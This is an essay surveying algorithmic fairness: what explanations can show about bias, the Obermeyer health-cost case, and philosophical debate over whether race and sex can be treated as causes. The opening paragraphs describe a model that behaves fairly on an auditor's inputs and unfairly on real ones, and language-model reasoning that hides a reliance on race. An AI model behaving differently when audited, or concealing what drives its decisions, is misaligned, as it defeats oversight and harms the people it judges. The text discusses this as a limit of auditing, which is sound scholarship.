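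Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, generalize such tricks into an argument that no explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. A developer could build a model that behaves like a fair one on every input the method tries, and like an unfair one on real applications. The method must give the same explanation for this model as for the fair one, because it gets the same outputs from both. The argument assumes that the developer can tell an auditor's inputs from real ones. It also does not apply to an auditor who can read the model's weights, although Balkır and colleagues point out that people have manipulated explanations computed from a network's gradients too.

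Explanations can also mislead when an engineer is trying to repair a model and has no motive to deceive anyone. A language model's written reasoning, for instance, can omit race even when race affects the model's decision. And if an engineer trains a model to get a low score for reliance on race, the score may fall while the discrimination continues. Deck and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Dimanov and others in which a sensitive attribute came to appear less important while the outcomes became less fair.

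### A health algorithm with the wrong target

The sceptics' best case involves no deception. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The system used insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but its makers deliberately left out race.

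Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. The system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

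The system's developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were close to unbiased, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A system that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

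To test this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the group (%) | Share of all patients' costs (%) | Share of all chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
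| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Changing the target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, while how well the models identified expensive or ill patients changed much less. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training procedure. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

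Doctors made the final decisions about whom to enrol, but they corrected very little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients in each band of scores whom a model predicted to be the most ill would have given 26.9 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that outsiders can document a disparity but usually have to guess at its cause. They could find the cause because they knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, and once they knew the cause, the remedy was fairly obvious. If understanding a model includes knowing what it was trained to predict, the case supports a link between understanding and correction, because the explanation led directly to a large fix.

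But the case counts against the narrower claim that one should look for the cause inside the model. Nobody needed to know how the system combined diagnoses and past bills into a score. Tracing every step would have revealed a good predictor of cost that never received a patient's race. An engineer could have erased whatever information about race remained in the other variables, but the system would still have been predicting cost instead of illness. At most, a close look might have shown how much the scores depended on past spending and led someone to ask whether spending was the right thing to predict, but asking the developers what the target was would have been quicker.

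Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that attempts to reduce bias in health care have mostly changed models, training procedures or decision thresholds, and that there has been little substantial work on the data.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends to language models. The health algorithm had one target, which its manufacturer could replace. An employer who asks a general-purpose language model to screen résumés did not choose its training data or its target, and usually can't change either. Editing the model's internals might then be a practical option even if the bias began in the data.

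### Testing the uses separately

Until recently, much of this dispute relied on examples and hypothetical failures. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether fairness and good explanations go together. They trained text classifiers on two English datasets in which people had marked the passages that justified the right answer. They used some training methods designed to reduce bias and others designed to make the model's explanations match those passages. They found that the two properties were unrelated, and that the methods for reducing bias did not always reduce it.

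A larger study gives explanations more credit, but only for some purposes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, examined hate-speech detection with five models, from the older BERT to Qwen3-8B, and 16 variants of explanation methods. They measured unfairness by changing the group that a comment mentions:

unfairness = | P(original comment) − average of P(comment with another group) |

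P is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose for the original comment. Suppose a model calls a comment about Muslims toxic with probability 0.80. When the same comment is changed to be about Christians, the probability is 0.65, and when it is changed to be about Jews, the probability is 0.55. The average of those two is 0.60, so the unfairness is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

They first tested whether explanations could pick out biased predictions. For each comment, they recorded how much weight an explanation gave to the words naming a group. The better methods worked well. When the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into two halves by one such score, unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower. They also asked a much larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether each prediction relied on bias. Unfairness averaged 4.42 points among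 the predictions it flagged and 2.35 among the rest, so it missed a good deal of the unfairness.

This success is less surprising than it looks, because one of the best methods deletes the group word and records how the output changes, which is very close to how Wang and colleagues measure unfairness. The researchers also had to supply a list of group words, so the method could not have found a bias that nobody had thought of. The methods that reflected the model's workings most faithfully were not necessarily the best at detecting bias, which casts doubt on the idea that understanding the model made detection possible.

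Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues used explanations to rank models by how heavily each relied on group words, and compared this with measuring unfairness directly on a sample of comments. No explanation method consistently matched the direct measurement, which perfectly ranked the models that worked from written prompts. The researchers suspect that debiasing changes the explanation scores themselves, so scores from different models aren't comparable. This supports the sceptics' argument for measuring a model's unfairness directly.

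The third test was about altering a model. During training, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on group words:

total loss = task loss + α × reliance on group words

A larger α pushes the model harder to ignore those words. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments. Other measures of bias improved in some settings, usually with little loss of accuracy. After training, most kinds of explanation could still detect the remaining bias, but attention-based ones became much worse at it. The fear that training against an explanation would merely hide the bias was therefore justified for only some methods.

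This is evidence that explanations can help reduce bias, but it doesn't show that a person has to understand them, because the computer calculates the penalty without anyone reading it. The improvement also depended on measuring outcomes. Dimanov and colleagues used a similar penalty in 2020 with worse results. Wang and colleagues think their own results were better because they chose α by checking both fairness and accuracy, while the earlier team checked only accuracy.

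### Fair outcomes from unfair reasoning

If direct measurement works so well, one might decide to do without explanations. Popoola and Sheppard argue that this would miss a kind of unfairness. They describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, both of whom the model approves. The model counts debt more heavily against the applicant in group 1, and gives the applicant in group 0 more credit for income. The outcomes are equal, but the model has judged the two applicants by different standards. Popoola and Sheppard propose a further requirement:

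P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b)

E is the explanation, X is everything relevant to the decision, and A is the group. Among people with the same X, each explanation should occur equally often in every group.

A made-up example shows what this adds. Suppose a model scores group 0 by 2I − D and group 1 by I − 2D, where I is income and D is debt, and approves anyone who scores above 2. If two applicants, one from each group, both have an income of 5 and a debt of 1, they score 9 and 3, so both get the loan. If they both have a debt of 2 instead, they score 8 and 1, and only the applicant in group 0 gets it. The model passed the first test because the auditor happened to try applicants with little debt.

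An auditor could have found this without an explanation of the model, by changing the group on an application with more debt. But a real application has hundreds of details and nobody can test every combination, so it would help to know that the model treats debt differently for the two groups. By Popoola and Sheppard's own argument, an auditor can't safely learn this from a method that uses only inputs and outputs. The auditor would need a model simple enough to read, or would have to look inside a more complex one.

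## The objection that race and sex are not separable causes

Much fairness research relies on comparing cases that differ only by group, such as Popoola and Sheppard's two loan applicants or, ideally, the paired résumés in an audit study. Some philosophers, sociologists and legal scholars think these comparisons misdescribe race and sex. They deny that a person's race or sex could change while everything else about the person stayed the same.

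### Counterfactual fairness

The criterion that depends most openly on such a change is counterfactual fairness. Under the definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, a model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

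for every possible decision y and every other group a′. Here Ŷₐ′ is the decision that would result from the intervention do(A = a′), X is everything else observed about the person, and U is the background factors that nobody observes. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both sides describe the same person.

Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women overall, but the gap vanished within departments. A simplified university with two departments shows how the calculation works. Maths admits 60 percent of its applicants and history admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. Among both men and women, interest in maths is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Men apply to maths if their interest is above 20, and women apply only if theirs is above 80. Everyone else applies to history. The university therefore admits 52 percent of men and 28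 percent of women.

Suppose a woman has applied to history. To work out what would have happened to her as a man, Kusner and colleagues use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models:

1. Infer the background variables. Since she chose history, her interest in maths is somewhere between 0 and 80.
2. Change the attribute. Set her sex to male and leave her interest as it was.
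3. Recompute whatever depends on sex. As a man she would have applied to maths if her interest was above 20, which has a probability of 60/80, or 75 percent. Her chance of admission would have been 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent.

Her actual chance is 20 percent. The process is therefore not counterfactually fair to her, even though both departments ignore sex.

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to base decisions only on facts that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, but there may be very few of these. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students, and believed that race and sex had affected every mark in the data. They therefore assumed that each student had a hidden level of knowledge, independent of race and sex, which influenced all the marks. They estimated this level and predicted grades from it. The typical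 prediction error was 0.929, versus 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable generally couldn't identify the right set. They regard such models as provisional conjectures.

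### Permitted and forbidden paths

Many people would say that the imaginary university has done nothing wrong, because each department treats men and women alike. Path-specific fairness accommodates this view by letting the attribute influence a decision along some routes but not others. Kusner and colleagues apply it to Berkeley. They accept the route from sex through department to admission because they judge that applicants control their choice of department. They count any effect of sex on admission that bypasses department as discrimination.

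To test this, one changes the applicant's sex but keeps the department she chose. The woman who applied to history has a 20 percent chance of admission either way, so the university passes. The same admissions process therefore fails one version of the test and passes the other, and the versions differ only in a moral judgement about how people choose what to study. Kusner and colleagues wrote that free will overrides whatever cultural background led to the women's choices. A year later, Loftus and colleagues left room for the opposite view.

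### The but-for test

In American discrimination law, the but-for test addresses a similar question, whether a person would have suffered the harm but for their race or sex. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) recounts that Pearl supports a causal theory of discrimination by citing *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which the court said the central question is whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way if "everything else had been the same". Mossé and colleagues argue that audit studies, causal criteria of fairness and federal employment discrimination law all use the same causal notion of discrimination.

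Pearl's diagram of Berkeley has three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. The equations behind it are

D = f(S) and A = g(S, D)

where S is sex, D is department and A is now admission. Pearl understands the direct arrow as intentional discrimination. To measure it, one might imagine that everyone applies to maths, and compare the admission rate when they all report being male with the rate when they all report being female. At the imaginary university both rates are 60 percent, so the direct effect is zero. If "everything else" includes the department, the but-for test gives the same answer.

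The fit with the law is imperfect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that Title VII, the employment statute, also forbids a practice if sex was "a motivating factor" alongside others. *Disparate Causes* adds that legal scholars do not consider the *Carson* decision especially important.

### No causation without manipulation

Statisticians doubted that race and sex could be treated as causes long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, a position known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation". A training course can cause someone to get a job, because an employer could send some applicants on it and not others. But as Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual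 Causal Thinking*, Holland held that an attribute can change only if the individual changes and is no longer the same unit.

The reason lies in how these statisticians define an effect. The effect of a treatment t on an individual u, compared with no treatment c, is

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

where Yₜ(u) is the outcome with the treatment and Y꜀(u) the outcome without it. The same individual has to appear in both terms. If nobody could be the same person with a different race, the subtraction has no meaning.

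Another difficulty is that race and sex are assigned at birth, while nearly everything an employer might want to hold constant comes later, including schooling, work history and manner of speaking. If race affected those things, comparing people who match on them removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected Washington Metro ridership. Imagining that inauguration requires changing earlier events too, such as who turned out to vote.

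Pearl argues that a variable can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it in practice, because a causal model specifies what would happen if the variable took a different value. The moon, for example, causes the tides, although nobody can move it. Lewis (2026), in *Non-Manipulable Causes*, summarises a 2018 paper in which Pearl applies this reasoning to race, gender and obesity. Kohler-Hausmann cites a similar reply from the economist James Heckman, who thought Holland had confused measuring an effect with defining one.

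Kusner and colleagues also find it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once.

This seems a good answer to Holland, but Kohler-Hausmann has a different objection. She agrees that practical limits are irrelevant, but thinks there is no isolated thing called race that even someone with unlimited power could change.

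### Sex on its own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the argument about sex, using Pearl's diagram of Berkeley admissions. They begin with modularity, the requirement that each mechanism in a causal diagram can be altered without changing the others. Pearl's diagram can separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through department only if the arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission stand for separate mechanisms in this sense. Otherwise one could not have everyone apply to the maths department and then ask what difference sex makes there.

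This constrains what the variable "sex" can be. If sex would influence admissions committees in the same way whatever subjects men and women studied, it must exist and have its effects apart from those patterns of study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this supposed thing sex-on-its-own. It would be a trait of an individual body, like having size 8 feet, and women would simply be the people who share it.

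They then argue that a trait of that kind couldn't explain why sex discrimination matters. Suppose an admissions officer rejects everyone with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, and it might be wrong, but any wrong has nothing to do with the social standing of people with attached earlobes, because they have no particular standing. If schools and families steered these people towards the humanities and regarded them as unsuited to mathematics, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is because belonging to the group would then include being treated in these ways.

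They conclude that many of the supposed effects of sex partly constitute it as a social status. In a causal relation, such as a rock breaking a window, the rock and the window exist independently, and the throw comes before the break. In a constitutive relation, the parts together make the whole what it is at the same moment, as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom doesn't show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what remains is no longer water.

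If the argument is right, Pearl's diagram is wrong to show sex and the pattern of department choices as separate things, because the pattern is part of what sex is in our society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that "Math is a male-y thing". At a university where as many women as men applied to maths, being a woman applying to maths would mean something different, and the committee might respond to it differently. They see no reason why the committee's behaviour in that world should settle whether it discriminates in ours.

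The earlobe example makes a good case that the wrong of discrimination depends on social facts, but it is less clear that those facts are part of what sex is. Someone could reply that sex is a physical trait, and that acting on it is especially wrong because of how society treats people who have it. On that view, social patterns explain why discrimination is wrong but are not part of the category itself, so the arrows in the causal diagram can stay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that fully defending the view that social relations constitute race and sex is beyond the scope of their paper, so readers who reject that view have less reason to accept the paper's conclusion.

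### What makes someone Catholic

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the point is easier to see with religion. Suppose a researcher wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome, and has data on whether people attend Sunday Mass, believe in the resurrection and accept papal infallibility. The researcher could draw causal arrows from "Catholic" to these beliefs and practices, or the other way around. Neither direction seems right, because it is unclear what being Catholic means apart from these beliefs and practices.

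With a modular diagram, a researcher could change "Sunday Mass at church" to "Saturday service at a synagogue" for every Catholic and leave everything else in place, including Catholicism's meaning, its connection with the Pope and its effects on other things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is absurd. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday, the religion would have changed, and we could no longer assume that being Catholic had the same consequences.

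They don't deny that individuals vary. Their hypothetical example, Clara, is a Catholic who rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. An experimenter can describe Clara to an employer and observe the response. But the Pope is a Catholic figure whatever Clara thinks, so an employer's response to a belief about papal infallibility can't be free of associations with Catholicism. Comparing Clara with a more orthodox Catholic therefore doesn't separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the religion.

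Counterfactual fairness applies to one person at a time. If a single woman at the imaginary university had applied to maths instead of history, maths would still have been a male subject, so there seems to be an answer to how the committee would have treated her. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relations in society, and that individual cases matter only for what they reveal about those relations. This is persuasive for someone who wants to know how sex works in a society, but less so for an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected.

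The argument also does not show that every consequence of sex is constitutive. Catholicism has causes and effects as well as constituents, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that an uncle's influence might cause someone to become Catholic. A critic of a particular diagram would have to show which of its arrows represent constitutive relations rather than causal ones, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to decide that.

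Their alternative is a constitutive diagram, which would show how social practices, beliefs and relations combine to make a group what it is. For sex, it might include the expectation that men are better suited to maths and the fact that more men apply. Readers of the diagram would ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if one of these elements changed, rather than how much of an admissions gap runs through each path, as they would with a causal diagram. People could then debate which ways of acting on the category are wrong.

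The constitutive diagram is still more a proposal than a method. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't construct one for sex or give rules for testing one against data, so a university that wanted to know whether its admissions were fair could not yet calculate anything from it. They might reply that calculating the wrong quantity exactly is no better.

### Race as a treatment

Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race a year earlier. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy walks around New York made up as a white man, and a bank lends him $50,000 without asking for identification. The sketch works like an audit study, and it shows that a person's apparent race can be changed. She objects to the further claim that such a change isolates the effect of race.

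Like most social scientists, she holds a constructivist view of race. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, rather than biology, created the racial categories Americans now use and made certain physical features into signs of them. If so, a name or a skin colour is only a sign of race. When an employer reads the name Jamal, race affects how the employer interprets the applicant's qualifications, so it is not simply added to a neutral set of qualifications.

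She compares this with trying to measure the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay. One could ask why an economic outcome differs between the two countries. But it would make no sense to strip away their history, institutions, language and culture to isolate the effect of Germanness, because nothing would be left.

Kohler-Hausmann instead treats discrimination as what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cowardly, for example, says what sort of act it was and also criticises it. In her view, an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To identify discrimination, a person therefore needs to know what the category consists of and to have a view about what is fair, and measuring an effect cannot supply that view.

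She nevertheless accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination. In her view, Bertrand and Mullainathan's results are compelling because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials should get the same response whatever their race. *Disparate Causes* supports this by asking why researchers compare Emily with Lakisha but never Katie with Claire. Employers may well prefer Katie to Claire, or the reverse, which would be just as irrational. Researchers choose names that signal race because they already know what race means in the American labour market.

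The disagreement matters in court. Judges often ask plaintiffs to show that someone of another race in a similar situation received different treatment. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), plaintiffs did this statistically, showing that police stopped more people in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after allowing for crime rates and other differences between areas. But the history that created a disadvantage could also make it harder to prove. Kohler-Hausmann notes that the same analysis might fail in a more segregated city, where few if any White neighbourhoods resemble the Black ones closely enough for comparison.

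A court can look for discrimination without requiring a matched comparison. In *Pyke v. Cuomo* (2001), Native Americans living on a reservation alleged that New York had denied them police protection because they were Native American. The trial court ruled against them, in part because they had not identified a similar group that the police treated better. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that such a group would be difficult or impossible to find and that the trial court's rule would let the police lawfully ignore the reservation out of hostility. The plaintiffs did not have to identify such a group, but they still had to prove that the police refused to help them because they were Native American.

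### Which counterfactual?

Even someone who thinks a change of race makes sense has to decide what else would change with it. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To test whether an employer treated him fairly, one needs to know how it would have treated his White counterpart, Greg. But there are several candidates:

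- Greg attends the same school and also has a 3.7, as in an ordinary audit study.
- Greg attends the same school and has a 3.9, because White students there get higher grades on average.
- Greg attends a mostly White school nearby and has a 3.82, which reflects the national gap in grades.

An employer might treat Jamal exactly like the first Greg and worse than the second. The data can show how large each gap in grades is, but not which gap the employer ought to correct for. To apply path-specific fairness, someone has to decide which effects of race on grades are unfair. *Disparate Causes, pt. II* argues that people will revise that decision whenever it leads to results they find unjust. If so, their judgement about the results determines what counts as unfair, and the causal model adds little. That conclusion may be too strong, because people also revise their judgements about results when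 they learn how the results arose. For instance, learning that Berkeley's gap vanished within departments could reasonably change someone's mind about the university.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make a more general case. Their example is the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." On one standard theory, this is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most like ours in which she isn't Latina. But it is hard to say what makes a world similar to ours. Kasirzadeh and Smart borrow a well-known example: it seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and war followed is drastically unlike ours, so a simple measure of similarity might favour a world in which the button failed.

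Causal models avoid this problem because their equations determine what changes and what stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that somebody has to choose the equations, and that people in different social positions may choose differently. Whether Nora's race made a difference could therefore depend on which of two reasonable models is used.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask what race would have to be for anyone to set it to a new value. If race is a set of inherited biological features, one can imagine changing only those features, but they consider this view of race scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they think it arguably can't vary separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. They argue this last point only briefly, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue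 more fully for a similar conclusion.

Kasirzadeh and Smart don't reject counterfactuals altogether, but they list questions designers should answer before using them, such as which conception of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it, what they are holding fixed and why, and what is lost by treating race as a variable. Designers could answer all of these and still use counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues partly address disagreements about the equations by proposing to make a predictor approximately fair under several competing models at once. This would help if the models disagreed about how race affects grades, but not if all of them were wrong to separate race from its surroundings.

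*Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the view that Pearl's but-for question contains a conceptual error because it treats race as only skin type. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* is more cautious. It argues that race often violates the conditions needed to infer that something is a cause, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is one.

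### What the argument would rule out

If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, nobody can define discrimination as the effect of race or sex alone. This would undermine both the direct effect in Pearl's diagram and path-specific fairness, which must separate sex from its effects before it can permit some of those effects and forbid others. Counterfactual fairness would fail as a definition for the same reason. It would be unclear what it means to ask what would have happened to the woman who applied to history if she had been a man with the same interest in maths.

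The argument would also weaken the legal distinction between disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of race, and disparate impact, where a neutral rule affects one race more. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this distinction can't rest on the idea that race causes the first and something else causes the second, since that something else may be part of what race is. She allows that lawmakers could draw the line on other grounds.

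Even if this objection is right, people could still report that Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women, or that employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names, and argue that these facts are unjust. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't claim that every decision that considers sex is wrong, or that people should give up formal models. Researchers could also still use causal methods if their variable represented something narrower or more complex than race alone, such as an employer's perception of race, a signal like a name, a bundle of separate traits, or a summary of more detailed social facts. In a later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that the predominant approach already defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates that effect with disparate treatment.

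The objection concerns models of society. When Pearl draws separate arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission, he makes a modularity assumption about how applicants and universities behave, and it may be false. The parts of a computer program are more straightforwardly separable. An engineer can delete G from the scoring rule S = 2E + C + G and leave the other terms unchanged, or set one entry of a network's activations to zero without altering its weights. The network may then behave in unexpected ways, because its components work in combination, but the engineer can run it and observe the result. This experiment is possible on any view of the nature of race or sex, although the view might affect whether the engineer can rightly describe the deleted number as the applicant's race.

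## Replies that keep race and sex as causes

Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on invented résumés, not anyone's race, yet most readers of their study conclude that employers turned applicants away because of race. Defenders of causal models want to explain why that conclusion is sound, even if race cannot vary separately from the social facts that make it up. Most of them replace race as the cause with something related that an experimenter can change, such as a belief or a name. A more recent reply keeps race as the cause but describes it at a different level from its parts.

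### What the employer perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, concede the most. They propose that researchers study the perception of a trait instead of the trait. To ask whether a jury sentenced a man to death because he was Black, a researcher would imagine the jury perceiving the same man as White, without having to imagine him with a different race.

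The proposal also helps with the problem that race comes before nearly everything a researcher might hold constant. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, dates the treatment from the moment a decision-maker first perceives the person's race. An applicant's schooling and work history come before that moment, so a researcher can hold them constant without removing part of the effect. Greiner notes that a whole lawsuit sometimes depends on which facts came first.

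This method works only if there is a particular decision-maker, such as a jury or a firm defending a lawsuit. There is no single moment at which "the public" perceives a candidate's race. Greiner therefore accepts that the method cannot estimate the effect of a candidate's race on elections, or of gender on salaries nationwide.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) thinks the proposal ties discrimination too closely to such details. Someone who reads an audit study's results doesn't need to know how many people sat on each hiring committee, or when each of them noticed the name. Weinberger also points out that perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal diagram. If an applicant loses a job because earlier discrimination kept her from gaining a qualification, the current employer's perception of her race can't explain why she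 lacks it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) make a different criticism in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, about what people perceive when they perceive race. They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. Ursula shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. Some viewers see her in a pointy hat and others in a flat one. The first group may see a witch casting a spell, and the second a woman talking to herself. It would be misleading to say that both groups saw the same act and differed only in what they thought of the woman.

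Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race often works like the hat. They cite research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if they took the person pushing to be Black. This creates a problem for the quantity that researchers usually try to estimate, which for a study of prosecutors is

average of [ Y(Black, x) − Y(White, x) ]

Here Y is whether the prosecutor files charges, and x is everything else in the file, such as having no previous arrests. The formula has the same x in both terms, but matching the defendants on x can make them differ in how unusual x seems to the prosecutor. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a Black defendant. Similarly, if both defendants were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find only the White one out of place.

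Someone therefore has to decide which similarities between two people entitle them to the same treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard this as a moral question. In 2022 Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and White people at similar rates when their files matched, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, this finding is evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat matching files alike.

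The criticism is stronger against the usual interpretation of these studies than against the studies themselves. An employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha has responded to the name, whatever else the name brought to mind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from much of this research. They object that researchers present those conclusions as following from method alone, when the conclusions also depend on a theory of race and a view about fairness.

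### The name as a signal

Weinberger keeps more of the ordinary claim that race made the difference. On his account, an audit study changes a signal of race in order to measure an effect of race. He uses three variables:

C → S → Y

C is the category (race, in the résumé experiment), S is the signal (the name) and Y is the outcome (the callback). The signal has to indicate the category reliably, so Bertrand and Mullainathan checked how people interpreted each name.

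An ordinary intervention on S would cut its connection with C. If everyone in a society received a name by lottery, an employer could learn nothing about race from names. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the experimenter instead gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. The applicant's race stays the same, but the employer reads the name as a sign of another race because names outside the experiment do indicate race.

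The effect is therefore due to race rather than the name, and other signals could also reveal a person's race. Researchers may not even have to choose a signal. Weinberger describes a 2006 study by Grogger and Ridgeway that compared police traffic stops by day and by night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, night-time stops show what the racial disparity would be without that information. A larger disparity by day is then evidence of discrimination, even though the researchers didn't change any driver's appearance.

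Weinberger uses an analogy to argue that this does not assume race exists apart from society. An experimenter who wants to know whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The extra value of an original is a social convention, but buyers still care whether the painting is authentic, and they treat the label only as evidence of that. Weinberger thinks race can likewise be a status that a society gives people and still be more than the signs by which others detect it.

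Weinberger uses the same reasoning against an example of Kohler-Hausmann's. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann thinks an anthropologist who studied the effects of capes would miss the point, because people make way for Royals. Weinberger agrees that such an experiment wouldn't explain why Royals are privileged, but he thinks dressing a Non-Royal in a cape would be a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat the two groups differently.

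It is hard to know which signals to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man took Hillary Clinton's part and a woman took Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Clinton's sex may still have harmed her, because the same smile may mean something different on a man. The director could have had the actor smile less, but would then have had to check every other gesture too.

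Weinberger accepts that a claim of discrimination has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals has no clear end. That is a large concession to Kohler-Hausmann, since many decisions involve meeting people face to face. A written application is a favourable case for the method because the employer knows only what is on the page. Even there, the method can't separate race from class, because whoever chooses the names has already assumed where one ends and the other begins.

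Weinberger nevertheless thinks that giving up causal claims about race would cripple the law. Employers may often reject someone out of plain dislike. If nobody could distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about that person, courts couldn't tell racial discrimination from dislike.

### A bundle of sticks

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) describes race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can manipulate, rather than as a belief in someone else's mind or a single status behind the signals. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) reproduces the examples of skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status.

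Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue, as in an audit study, or compare members of one group who differ in some element of race, for instance by testing whether darker-skinned members earn less than lighter-skinned ones. Such comparisons can reveal differences that a single race variable would hide. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite findings that skin tone explains more of the economic variation in Haiti than ethnic and racial categories do, while the categories explain more in Guatemala.

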